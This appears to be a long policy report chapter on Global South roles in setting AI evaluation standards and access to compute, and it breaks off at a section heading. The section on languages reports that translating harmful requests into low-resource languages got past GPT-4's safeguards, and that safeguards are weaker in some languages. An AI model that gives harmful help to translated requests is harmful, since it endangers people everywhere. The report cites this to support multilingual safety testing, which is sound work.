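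Intelsat's history supports both sides. Forethought reports that within a month of Congress passing the satellite law in 1962, American officials had decided to leave the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, partly because they expected these countries to demand one vote per state. Many developing countries later joined anyway and benefited. Intelsat had to charge the same prices everywhere, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. The United States had wanted a system that covered the developing world because it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence there. Poor countries might not be able to count on a similar motive in AI.

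The first Intelsat agreement was temporary. The United States got favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. From 1973 its share of the votes was capped at 40 per cent, and each state had one vote in the organisation's assembly. Forethought's draft copies the idea of a temporary agreement, with permanent terms promised within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner.

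The timing would be much worse for excluded countries than in the 1960s. Everyone then expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so waiting improved the others' bargaining position. An AGI project might increase the lead of the country that controlled it, and Forethought accepts that the United States would then be less willing to give up influence. Southern governments would have a better chance if the first treaty already set the cap on the American share and its start date.

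## Who writes the evaluation standards

Specialists settle most of a testing standard's content before anyone votes on whether to adopt it. They decide which harm to look for, what to ask the system, in which languages, and what score is good enough. For frontier AI, companies, a few government institutes and voluntary standards committees make these decisions, mostly in rich countries and China, and no international body does.

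### Choosing which harms count

Each large developer decides for itself which dangers to test for before it releases a system. The lists vary, but most include cyberattacks, systems that escape human control, and help with biological and chemical weapons. The government institutes that test the same systems work from similar lists.

Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks, which come from the way an institution uses a system. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and an automated welfare system that allows no appeal. A model could pass every frontier test and still cause such harms, because the tests leave out the institutions and people around it.

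Much of the evidence on deployment risks in the Global South comes from *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026). Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published, independent audits of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia over the past decade. They found ten to fifteen on the strictest definition, and fewer than twenty when they included looser assessments. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

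The rest of the paper's evidence comes from six engagements by Eticas, the auditing organisation behind the paper. Only three were audits by the paper's own definition, and outsiders can check only one of them, a public audit of a Brazilian hospital system. The paper is a working draft. Its main recommendation, that funders should require independent evaluation, would bring work to organisations like Eticas.

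Galdon Clavell and Magaard also claim that no recently created AI governance institution monitors systems already in use. This is broadly true of the network of AI institutes, which mostly tests models, but too strong as a claim about every new institution. Orembo points to a scheme at Kenya's Communications Authority for supervising new AI applications. In 2025, a foundation set up by Singapore's government ran a pilot in which specialist firms tested generative AI applications that companies were using or about to use.

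Galdon Clavell and Magaard also wrongly describe the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science chaired by Yoshua Bengio, as the institute network's first report. According to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*, an interim version came out in May 2024, six months before the network's launch. The report has its own advisory panel, with members from the EU, the OECD, the UN and 30 countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. More Southern governments therefore had a chance to comment on the report than the network's membership would suggest. The report concentrates on the most capable general-purpose systems, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard complain, but it also discusses bias and the gap between countries in AI research.

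A Southern member of an AI body could ask it to add deployment risks to the list of harms. However, that member's government might itself run the systems in question, so its seat would not necessarily get its citizens' complaints onto the list. In March 2020 Eticas delivered an audit of a child-welfare system to a ministry in a Latin American country that it does not name, and neither the ministry nor the system's international funder released it. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International could not complete its audit of a government system that matches people's records across databases because it could not get access to the system.

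### Turning a harm into a test

Testers usually cannot measure a harm directly, so they measure a proxy instead. The unpublished child-welfare audit shows how much the choice of proxy matters. The system scored 3.9 million children, using 280 pieces of information about them and their families, to find those whose rights were at risk. From five candidate proxies, the project chose a child's entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families, because the model could predict that event best. Many abused children never enter such a programme, because places are short or their cases never reach the agency. The system therefore directed caseworkers to children who resembled past cases and away from those the state had never noticed.

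Tests of frontier models have the same difficulty. In the hypothetical rule on chemical weapons, whoever chooses the harmless task that stands in for making a nerve agent determines how well the test measures the real danger.

Universities and companies in the United States, Europe and China build most of the tests whose scores developers report. *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026), which summarises the UN scientific panel's July findings, notes that AI systems can memorise published answers. According to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*, the panel observed that test builders respond by keeping their questions private. This makes a high score more meaningful, but governments outside the testing team then cannot check whether the questions make sense for their own populations.

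In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a partnership that commits 200 million dollars in grants, model credits and technical support to health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that a generation of public services will depend on one commercial model and on benchmarks built by its vendor. They want part of such money to pay for independent evaluation and for tests that work on any model.

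A member from the Global South could ask for places on the teams that write tests. It could also ask for a rule requiring test designers to publish the proxy they chose and what it misses. Publishing this would take almost no work and would not reveal the test questions.

The skills for some of this work already exist. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas and a programme of the German development agency GIZ assessed thirteen AI systems in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, including a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a tool that estimates coffee yields in Uganda. They worked with the development teams and local experts, and found problems worth fixing in every system. These were light reviews, mostly of young projects whose developers cooperated, so they give little evidence of whether the same people could test a frontier model for knowledge of weapons.

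### Languages and populations

The UN panel's July report found that only about 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have the social, digital and data foundations needed for inclusion in AI systems. Phillips repeats its example of Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "you have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a sentence about intravenous insecticides.

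The panel returned to the subject in a brief on capacity-building, released on 22 November 2026. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, it found that AI systems perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get round safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. The panel sees evaluation sets written with native speakers as a way for countries to check systems for themselves. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that data and its governance have the highest reuse value of any investment in AI but currently attract the least money.

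A test set in a local language is a good example, since a country can run it on every new model, provided that developers do not obtain the questions and train on them. The brief has less authority than the July report because the panel's thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, according to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. However, other evidence supports the brief's claims about languages.

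The institutes' own tests are part of that evidence. In 2025 Singapore's institute led an exercise with partners from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in ten languages. Translators prepared more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. An AI model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked them.

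The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the gaps varied by type of harm. The automated grader was also less reliable in some languages, so a laboratory using only automated grading could report a safe result that a native speaker would reject. The participants concluded that prompts need cultural adaptation as well as translation, and that human graders need clearer instructions.

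The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Most are official or widely spoken languages in the participating countries. Kiswahili was the only African language, and Kenya the only African participant. Spanish and Portuguese were missing, and no Latin American government belongs to the network. Membership may not explain every gap, since the list included Farsi and Telugu without Iran or India taking part. But a Brazilian institute in the network would surely have asked for Portuguese.

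Developed countries have their own reasons to care about safety testing in small languages. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79 per cent of the requests, at least one translation got a harmful answer from GPT-4, compared with less than 1 per cent for the English originals. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but the panel's brief suggests that a gap remains. Someone in London who wants help with a weapon can paste a request into a translation tool, so testing only in English does not fully protect people in any country.

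The joint exercise used roughly 600 prompts per language. At that rate, covering the 50 African languages that the Masakhane African Language Hub works on would require about 30,000 translated prompts, plus people to grade the answers. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages. At a launch event in Delhi in February 2026, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft called covering more languages the central difficulty, because careful work with communities does not easily extend to thousands of languages and testers have to repeat it whenever the models change.

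Evaluators have to choose which people to test on as well as which language to use. The child-welfare system's developers left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training and test data, but the system still scored them every month. Eticas checked 2,874 patient records in Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital system, and found that its predictions that a patient aged 18 to 39 would die in hospital were right for 68 per cent of men and 39 per cent of women. The system also missed deaths disproportionately often among women of that age. An average for all patients would not have shown either difference.

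### Getting access to the model

Testers need different kinds of access to answer different questions. They can use the public version of a chatbot to find out whether it gives bad medical advice in Hausa. They usually need access to a model before release, without the filters that make it refuse, to find out whether it could help make a nerve agent. They may need a model's weights to study why it behaves as it does.

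Open-weight models are available to everyone, but developers decide who gets access to the most capable closed models. According to Orembo, the institutes' access depends on voluntary arrangements with the companies. Citizen Digital quotes the UN panel as saying that government experts mainly receive the test data "that developers choose to share", although the law requires some disclosures. Countries outside the institutes' network lack even these arrangements.

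Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that auditors can often work without a company's help. Researchers in Buenos Aires reconstructed the published method of a system that predicted teenage pregnancies and found contaminated training data. In other cases, Eticas has used outcome data, crowdsourced evidence and experiments run from outside the company. This approach works for a welfare system whose decisions have observable effects on people's lives, but not for a test of weapons knowledge, which is meant to find the danger before it harms anyone.

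Governments that buy AI systems can also make access for testers a condition of the contract. At the Bridgetown summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked for a similar condition, the power to cut off a supplier's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said, according to the UN News Service's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). A company could avoid the condition by giving up Barbados's small market and lose little revenue, but that would be harder if the fifteen countries of the Caribbean Community, or the African Union, adopted the same contract terms.

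### Setting the pass mark

For most frontier releases, the developer sets the pass mark that decides whether a measured result is acceptable. In audits, the pass mark often comes from the same source as the method. When Eticas audited Robot Laura, its standard was that the error rate for one group should be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the rate for a reference group. That range is the default in the American software toolkit Eticas used, and goes back to a rule of thumb in 1978 US guidance on job discrimination. Nobody in Brazil chose it for Brazilian hospitals, though it may be a sensible limit for them.

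The child-welfare audit shows that a pass mark also depends on which measure testers choose. The developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1, which was the chance that the model would rank a randomly chosen child who was later separated from the family above a randomly chosen child who was not. This high score describes ranking across all possible cut-offs. The system flagged the 5 per cent of children with the highest risk scores, and at that cut-off it caught 73 per cent of the children who were later separated. About three in every 1,000 children were separated, so among 100,000 children the system would flag 5,000, including about 220 of the 300 who were later separated.

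| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

This system would meet a standard that required a ranking score of at least 0.9, but not one that allowed it to miss no more than a tenth of the cases, since it misses more than a quarter. Only about one flagged child in 23 was later separated. Flagging more children would catch more cases but send caseworkers to thousands more families, and a poor municipality may not have enough staff for the families already on the list.

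The right pass mark can differ between countries. A district with one doctor for 30,000 people might accept a medical chatbot with an error rate that a German hospital would not tolerate, because the alternative is no advice. This argument does not extend to tests of whether a model helps people make a nerve agent, since one country's lenient pass mark endangers everyone. An international AI body could sensibly set common limits for dangers that cross borders and let each government set the limits for local harms.

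International bodies have sometimes set such limits by vote. In 2012 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, adopted limits for residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The vote was 69 to 67, with seven abstentions, so the proposal would have failed if one government had switched from yes to no. The United States and Brazil, which export meat, wanted the limits, and the EU and China opposed them. Governments' positions on this technical question followed their trade interests at least as much as the science.

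The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence help develop a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework with common tests. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026), its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel could therefore help with the methods, but governments would still have to set the minimum score a product needs before a company may sell it, because that is a prescription.

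Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* notes that the panel names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. It is also unclear whether the panel sets its own agenda.

### The formal standards committee

The main formal body for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a committee run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, with one vote per country. Participating members commit to voting and contributing, while observers can follow the work and comment.

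On paper this is one of the more open places to write AI rules. The usual ISO and IEC procedure has these steps:

1. A member proposes a new standard. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and in a committee of this size at least five must each name an expert to work on it.
2. The experts draft a text in a working group and try to reach consensus.
3. National bodies vote on the draft, including bodies outside the committee. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

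If 40 countries voted in the last step, eleven votes against could block a standard. African countries could do that on their own if enough of them voted. But a vote against a draft counts only if it comes with technical reasons, so a government without specialists cannot effectively oppose one.

European countries are the largest group of participating members. China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States also take part. Only a few African countries do, including Kenya and Uganda, and Latin America is also thinly represented. National counts understate the imbalance in drafting, because a large country can send many experts to a working group while a small one may send none. Companies and consultancies employ many of these experts and pay for their time.

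The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that a certificate covers an organisation's procedures and paperwork but does not show how any AI system behaves. They add that almost all the bodies that accredit certifiers are in the North, although India's accreditation body has recently begun adapting its framework.

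These standards are voluntary, but trade law gives them more force. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country that wrote a stricter test could face a complaint that it was blocking imports. But under the agreement, developing countries should not have to use standards that do not suit their needs. The agreement covers goods, so it probably does not apply to AI models sold as online services.

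A Southern standards body would gain most by sending an expert to the working groups for one or two chosen standards. Voting together with other Southern members at the final stage takes fewer resources, but by then they can usually only accept a text others wrote or have no standard.

### Recognising results abroad

Developers would rather not repeat in fifty countries a test they have passed in one, and governments with no testers of their own would like to rely on someone else's result. At the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, said that the world did not need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented", according to a United Nations transcript. Orembo reports that Pakistan's delegate complained at the same meeting that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards.

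Chemical safety has a working system of mutual recognition. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept each other's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed OECD test guidelines and good laboratory practice. Countries outside the OECD can join, as Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, South Africa and Thailand have. A laboratory in Pretoria can therefore run a toxicity study that regulators in Berlin must accept. These countries now take part in the related work, but OECD members had already written many of the guidelines when they joined.

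Mutual recognition of chemical tests works because a chemical behaves the same way in Pretoria and in Berlin, but an AI model may not. Other countries could reasonably accept a finding that a model cannot help with nerve agents, if the testers tried more than one language. A finding that it gives sound medical advice in English is weak evidence about its advice in Tigrinya. Mutual recognition for AI should therefore cover results about what a model can do, but not results about how well it serves a particular population. Otherwise, poor countries would be accepting assurances that never applied to them.

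Under a fair mutual recognition agreement, the United Kingdom would have to act on a Kenyan finding that a model's safeguards fail in Kiswahili, just as Kenya would rely on a British finding about weapons. Governments with strong laboratories might resist that, at least until the Kenyan laboratory had a track record.

### A Southern research network and regional centres

Several groups want to build testing capacity in the South instead of waiting for seats on bodies elsewhere. A group of research organisations launched a network for this purpose at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that speakers at the launch called it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology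 in Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil, and International Innovation Corps.

The network planned five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages;
- a classification of harms related to gender, as the basis for a better database of incidents;
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems;
- new evaluation methods, applied first to effects on jobs;
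- tests of whether AI tools for health information help doctors.

These cover steps that the existing institutes leave out. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained at the launch why translation is not enough. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking literally means she has thrown away water, so a health chatbot could miss an emergency. An African test writer would be more likely to think to test for this than one in San Francisco.

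The network has no government members and no power over companies. Its best hope of access is the voluntary commitments AI companies made in Delhi just before the launch, to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual benchmarks. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said that "there is no penalty of not being safe". Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, worried that too many such networks were starting at once, including others in Africa and China, and asked them to coordinate.

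Orembo prefers a regional institute under the African Union, because most African countries cannot build their own laboratories for sophisticated evaluation. It would pool specialists and could produce evidence from African settings. Podar, Baffour and colleagues made a similar case in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, before the Paris summit of February 2025. They asked rich countries for a study, within six months, of the obstacles to safety institutes in the South, with institutes to follow within two years. They also proposed joint evaluations across continents and stress tests for language and cultural bias.

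A regional institute that reported to the African Union's governments might hesitate to criticise a welfare system run by one of them. If a foreign donor paid for the institute, the donor might choose what it studied. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept the donors' influence and want to use it. They argue that testing capacity grows where someone pays for tests, and that about a dozen institutions provide most of the money for AI in international development. If these funders made independent evaluation and publication a condition of every grant, auditors would have steady work.

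They compare this with medical research. After trial registration became mandatory, the share of large, publicly funded heart trials with positive results fell from 57 to 8 per cent, because researchers could no longer choose afterwards which outcome to report. The comparison supports compulsory publication more than it supports their claim about capacity, because medicine already had plenty of trained researchers, while a grant condition in Malawi would initially send many funders to auditors in Europe.

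### Rare expertise and secret tests

People who run frontier tests have serious reasons to keep the group of testers small. A test of weapons knowledge needs chemists or biologists who know the dangerous answers, questions that would help an attacker, and a version of the model without its usual refusals. Every additional team increases the chance of a leak. A leaked test also stops working, because a developer can train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Companies also often give outside testers only a few weeks before a release.

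Secrecy is a good reason to limit who handles the test questions, but it does not justify having the same few governments choose which harms to test for, approve the method, set the pass mark or see the result. None of these tasks requires a chemist with a security clearance. Tests for local languages, bias and medical advice need secrecy only for the questions, and many can be run on the public version of a model.

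The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends samples from its inspections to designated laboratories in member states, without telling them where the samples came from. Laboratories must pass regular proficiency tests to stay designated, so competence determines who gets the work. Laboratories in China, India and Pakistan have qualified alongside Western ones. But as late as 2021, more than twenty years after the organisation began its work, neither Africa nor Latin America had a designated laboratory. Opening a neutral test to all countries does not give poor countries the means to pass it.

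There is less evidence for the fear that more members would slow the work. Nine members finished the multilingual exercise in the months after the network's launch. But the exercise used open models and involved no dangerous secrets, and a group of 60 might be slower. A body could let a small team run each test and have the wider membership approve the programme once a year, so that no release would have to wait for a general meeting.

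Governments can also use security as a pretext for political exclusion. If only cleared staff could see the tests, whoever held the tests would decide who was cleared, and rivalry between the United States and China would soon determine whose scientists qualified. Published criteria and a right to appeal to members who do not run the tests would make such exclusions harder to hide.

### The Bridgetown summit

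Barbados and the UN held a meeting on many of these questions in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. A UN News preview published by Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), reported that about 150 participants were expected, in person and online. The Berliner Zeitung later reported more than 250. The guest list included ministers from Finland and Norway, AI companies, safety institutes and members of the UN panel. One round table covered risk management and model evaluation, and another covered access, inclusion and language. The programme left out military uses of AI.

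Before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that countries most exposed to global problems should help shape decisions about them, which was one reason for choosing Barbados. Mottley made the same case for small states at the summit. Guterres said 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

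The summit ended with a call for states to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risk. According to the UN News Service, the framework would establish common safety measures, testing methods and standards, and a minimum level of transparency for developers. Independent evaluators would check the most advanced models, and countries unable to implement the framework alone would get help.

Guterres wants a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework ready within a year, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Describing the framework to Goldberg, Gill also listed common terminology, comparable evaluations, shared lessons from serious incidents and near misses, and stronger national testing.

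The call does not legally bind the companies or the states that attended. Governments did not negotiate a text, and the Berliner Zeitung describes the closing statement as a political appeal by the two hosts, without firm promises of money. Before the summit, Gill said of the proposed framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. This is much weaker than the international institution that the Finnish-Norwegian appeal asks states to explore.

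A loose framework would suit governments that disagree about regulation. Nigeria and Barbados could both sign it and test different things. But the call does not specify who would write the common tests, set the pass marks or decide whether countries must accept each other's results. WAM reports that Guterres, in his opening speech, asked for assessments that are comparable but can be adapted to each country. Those aims conflict unless somebody decides which tests must be the same everywhere.

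Southern governments have a fairly short time to influence that decision. The next Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, Switzerland holds an AI summit in June, and the United Kingdom hosts the G20 in Manchester in December. Only the Dialogue is open to every state by right, and Guterres's deadline falls before the G20 meets. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push. An African or Caribbean group that brought its own draft list of harms and languages to New York would have a better chance than a group that came to comment on somebody else's list.

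The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that the United States or China had committed to the framework. At the Delhi summit in February, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Dawn. His government still signed the summit's main declaration, and it might also accept a framework with no obligations. Common tests that were voluntary for American companies would still help countries that want to check what they are buying, but they would not open an unreleased American model to inspection.

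## Who sets the terms of access to compute

Almost no government can produce the chips that chatbots run on, though a government can test a chatbot in its own languages without anyone's permission. Companies decide whom to supply with advanced chips, and a few states decide which of those sales are legal. Countries in the Global South mostly buy or rent chips on terms that others set.

### Where the chips are

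In October 2026 the Kenyan broadcaster Capital FM reported that Africa has about 18 per cent of the world's people and an estimated 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, while the United States has nearly 45 per cent of that capacity. Per person, the United States has roughly 300 times as much capacity as Africa. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store email or run bank websites.

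Figures for AI chips alone are older and more lopsided. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found cloud regions, the areas where a cloud company runs data centres and rents them to the public, in 39 countries. Of these, 30 offered graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The study calls countries with chips suited to training models the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to running finished models the "Compute South", and the rest, including more than 160 UN members, the "Compute Desert".

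The other figure comes from the research institute Epoch AI, which compared the performance of known GPU clusters in 2025. Its dataset covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the shares are rough estimates.

| What is counted | Result | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data-centre capacity | United States nearly 45%, Africa 0.6% | October 2026 | Capital FM |
| Performance of known GPU clusters | United States about 75%, China about 15% | 2025 | Gomes |
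| Public cloud regions with GPUs | United States and China 49, all others 52 | 2024 | Gomes |

### Who owns them

The cloud regions in South Africa belong largely to American and Chinese companies, so the location of compute is a poor guide to who owns it. The most quoted figure on ownership comes from Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who said on 19 November 2026 that five technology companies own more than 70 per cent of global AI computing capacity, according to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*. He does not name the companies or cite a source in the article.

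He probably meant the five American companies that spend the most on AI infrastructure: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The World Bank expects them to invest 775 billion dollars in 2026, nearly twice Pakistan's annual economic output, according to PhoneWorld's *Pakistan Among Most At-Risk Countries as AI Automates Knowledge Jobs* (2026). But a company's spending in one year does not show how much of the existing infrastructure it owns.

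Epoch's country shares allow a rough check of Türk's figure. If China has 15 per cent and none of the five companies is Chinese, the five would have to own more than four-fifths of the compute outside China. That leaves little for Elon Musk's xAI, specialist cloud companies, the Gulf states and government supercomputers. The figure is therefore possible but looks high, and is best cited as his claim.

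A joint statement by two coalitions of Southern civil society groups attributes over 90 per cent of AI data-centre capacity to "a handful" of American and Chinese corporations (Association for Progressive Communications, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, July 2026). Its summary page gives no source for the figure. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. That figure covers all companies from the two countries, not just a handful, and excludes data centres that companies keep for themselves.

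### How companies choose their customers

When chips are scarce, Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, decides which orders to fill first. Large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue, so a ministry that wants 500 chips is not an important customer. Cloud companies then decide where to build data centres, usually choosing places where customers can pay.

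The university in Nairobi from the earlier example would probably rent chips in Europe or South Africa and pay in dollars. Cloud companies commonly require new customers to apply for access to their most powerful chips, and they can refuse. If the university wanted to use a closed model instead of training its own, the developer's list of supported countries would have to include Kenya. Companies make these decisions without a government vote and need not give reasons.

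Money is often a greater obstacle than any of these rules. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, notes that many developing countries have high public debt and little room for costly AI industrial policies. He thinks they would do better to help businesses use AI productively. That is sensible advice for most poor countries, but businesses that use AI still depend on whoever owns the chips.

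### The American tiers of 2025 and what replaced them

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department published a rule on the spread of AI chips that sorted the whole world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. None of the 18 was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.
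- About 150 countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya and most of the Global South, each had a quota equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips up to the end of 2027. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington.
- About two dozen countries, including China, Iran and Russia, could expect refusal.

Large American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad only if they kept at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the first tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through third countries and to keep frontier training among allies.

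The US rule set the same chip quota for India as for Jamaica. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year did not count towards it, so it would have made little difference to most African buyers, who could not afford that many, but it would have mattered to India, Brazil and the Gulf states. Southern governments had no part in writing the rule or in removing it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Donald Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The department complained that the rule insulted dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier.

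Licence requirements then depended once again on older country lists, last tightened in October 2023. These lists are the best guide to a buyer's position in late 2026, although the department can move a country between them by notice. The table shows how they apply to buyers of the most advanced American chips.

| List | Examples from Africa, Latin America and South Asia | Licence |
|---|---|---|
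| None | Bangladesh, Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa, Sri Lanka | Not usually needed |
| Countries of concern over missiles or national security | Egypt, Pakistan | Needed, with approval likely |
| Countries under an American arms embargo | Afghanistan, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Nicaragua, Somalia, Sudan, Zimbabwe | Needed, with refusal likely |

Most countries in the three regions are in a better legal position than they were under the tiers. The Congo, which supplies the industry with cobalt, is an exception because it will probably not get a licence for the industry's best products. Pakistan's position is also worse than it appears in the table, since the US government has put many Pakistani companies on a separate blacklist.

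American rules also apply in unlisted countries. A data centre in Nairobi, for example, needs a licence if its parent company is headquartered in China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using the most advanced chips from Huawei, a Chinese company, could break American law anywhere in the world. A country that turns to China to avoid the licence rules may therefore still come under American law.

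### Rules that change without notice

In *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, a magazine essay from Pakistan, Tahir (2026) argues that the real problem is how easily the United States reverses its policy. His dates are unreliable, but his main example is sound. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made to comply with earlier limits. It reversed the decision three months later and then took 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. A government cannot plan a university or a health system around permission that can change this quickly.

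Tahir also reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from two frontier AI systems already in use, and restored access at the end of June under export-control obligations. By his account, it was the first time the United States had applied such controls to commercial models after release. If he is right, access to models is now as insecure as access to chips, which affects hospitals that rent diagnostic models as well as countries that buy supercomputers.

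Other chip-producing states have used the same power. In September 2025 Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, restricted chip exports to South Africa, which had been pressing it to move its representative office out of Pretoria, the capital. Taiwan suspended the restrictions within days to allow talks. No security body had examined the matter, and the dispute had nothing to do with AI.

China presents itself as a more reliable supplier. Tahir reports that Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years when he launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in July 2026. *China's AI wave*, an opinion article in Dawn, predicts that China will build dependence on its AI infrastructure, as it did with 5G networks. Buyers are still better off with two suppliers than one, because each has a reason to offer better terms. But China is short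 of advanced chips and has few to spare.

### Shared regional pools

Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies together give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs. Xinhua's report on the proposal doesn't mention who would allocate the machines or vote on the rules. The idea predates the summit. *Global AI Governance* (Zhong, Do and colleagues, 2025), a study built on a panel discussion at a UN science meeting, includes a similar one-line suggestion from an NGO expert. The civil society coalitions behind the 90 per cent figure want investment in "global public compute".

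SESAME, a research centre in Jordan, shows how neighbours can share expensive equipment even when they are enemies. It runs a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense light for studying materials. Its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Türkiye, and each has one vote on the council. Members pay annual dues, and European donors gave much of the equipment. Scientists apply for time on the machine, and independent experts rank the applications. A shared pool of AI compute could copy this model, including the separation between the governments that vote and the experts who allocate access.

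Banking sanctions kept Iran from paying its dues to SESAME for years, so a compute pool that included Somalia or Sudan could run into American rules. SESAME also reused parts of an old German machine, which would be a poor plan for AI because a GPU loses much of its value in about five years. Members of a pool would have to keep paying for new GPUs.

The European Union's joint supercomputing programme ties computing time more closely to payment. The EU helps buy machines that member states host, receives computing time in proportion to its contribution, and distributes that time through open calls. Under the same arrangement in West Africa, most of the computing time would go to whoever paid for the machine. If a foreign foundation or cloud company paid, it would need to give up that time for the pool to belong to the region in practice.

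Some Southern governments are building national pools of compute instead. Pakistan's 1 billion dollar programme to 2030 covers shared GPUs, a multilingual national model, 1,000 doctoral scholarships and training for a million people, according to BolNews' *World Bank*. The information technology minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, said in November 2026 that private investors and foreign partners were involved and that the programme aimed to reduce dependence on foreign resources (Arab News' *Pakistan warns foreign AI could threaten cultural, religious identity*). The private investors will presumably expect a say in who uses the GPUs.

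A richer Southern state might also supply a poorer one. At a meeting in New York in September 2026, officials and philanthropists discussed how the United Arab Emirates' computing capacity could support AI development led by other countries, including through an Emirati programme for Africa (Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026)). In that case the Emirates would pay for the computing capacity and allocate it, and African governments would have no vote. The Emirates need American licences for their chips, so an African user would depend on decisions in both Abu Dhabi and Washington.

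### The Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building

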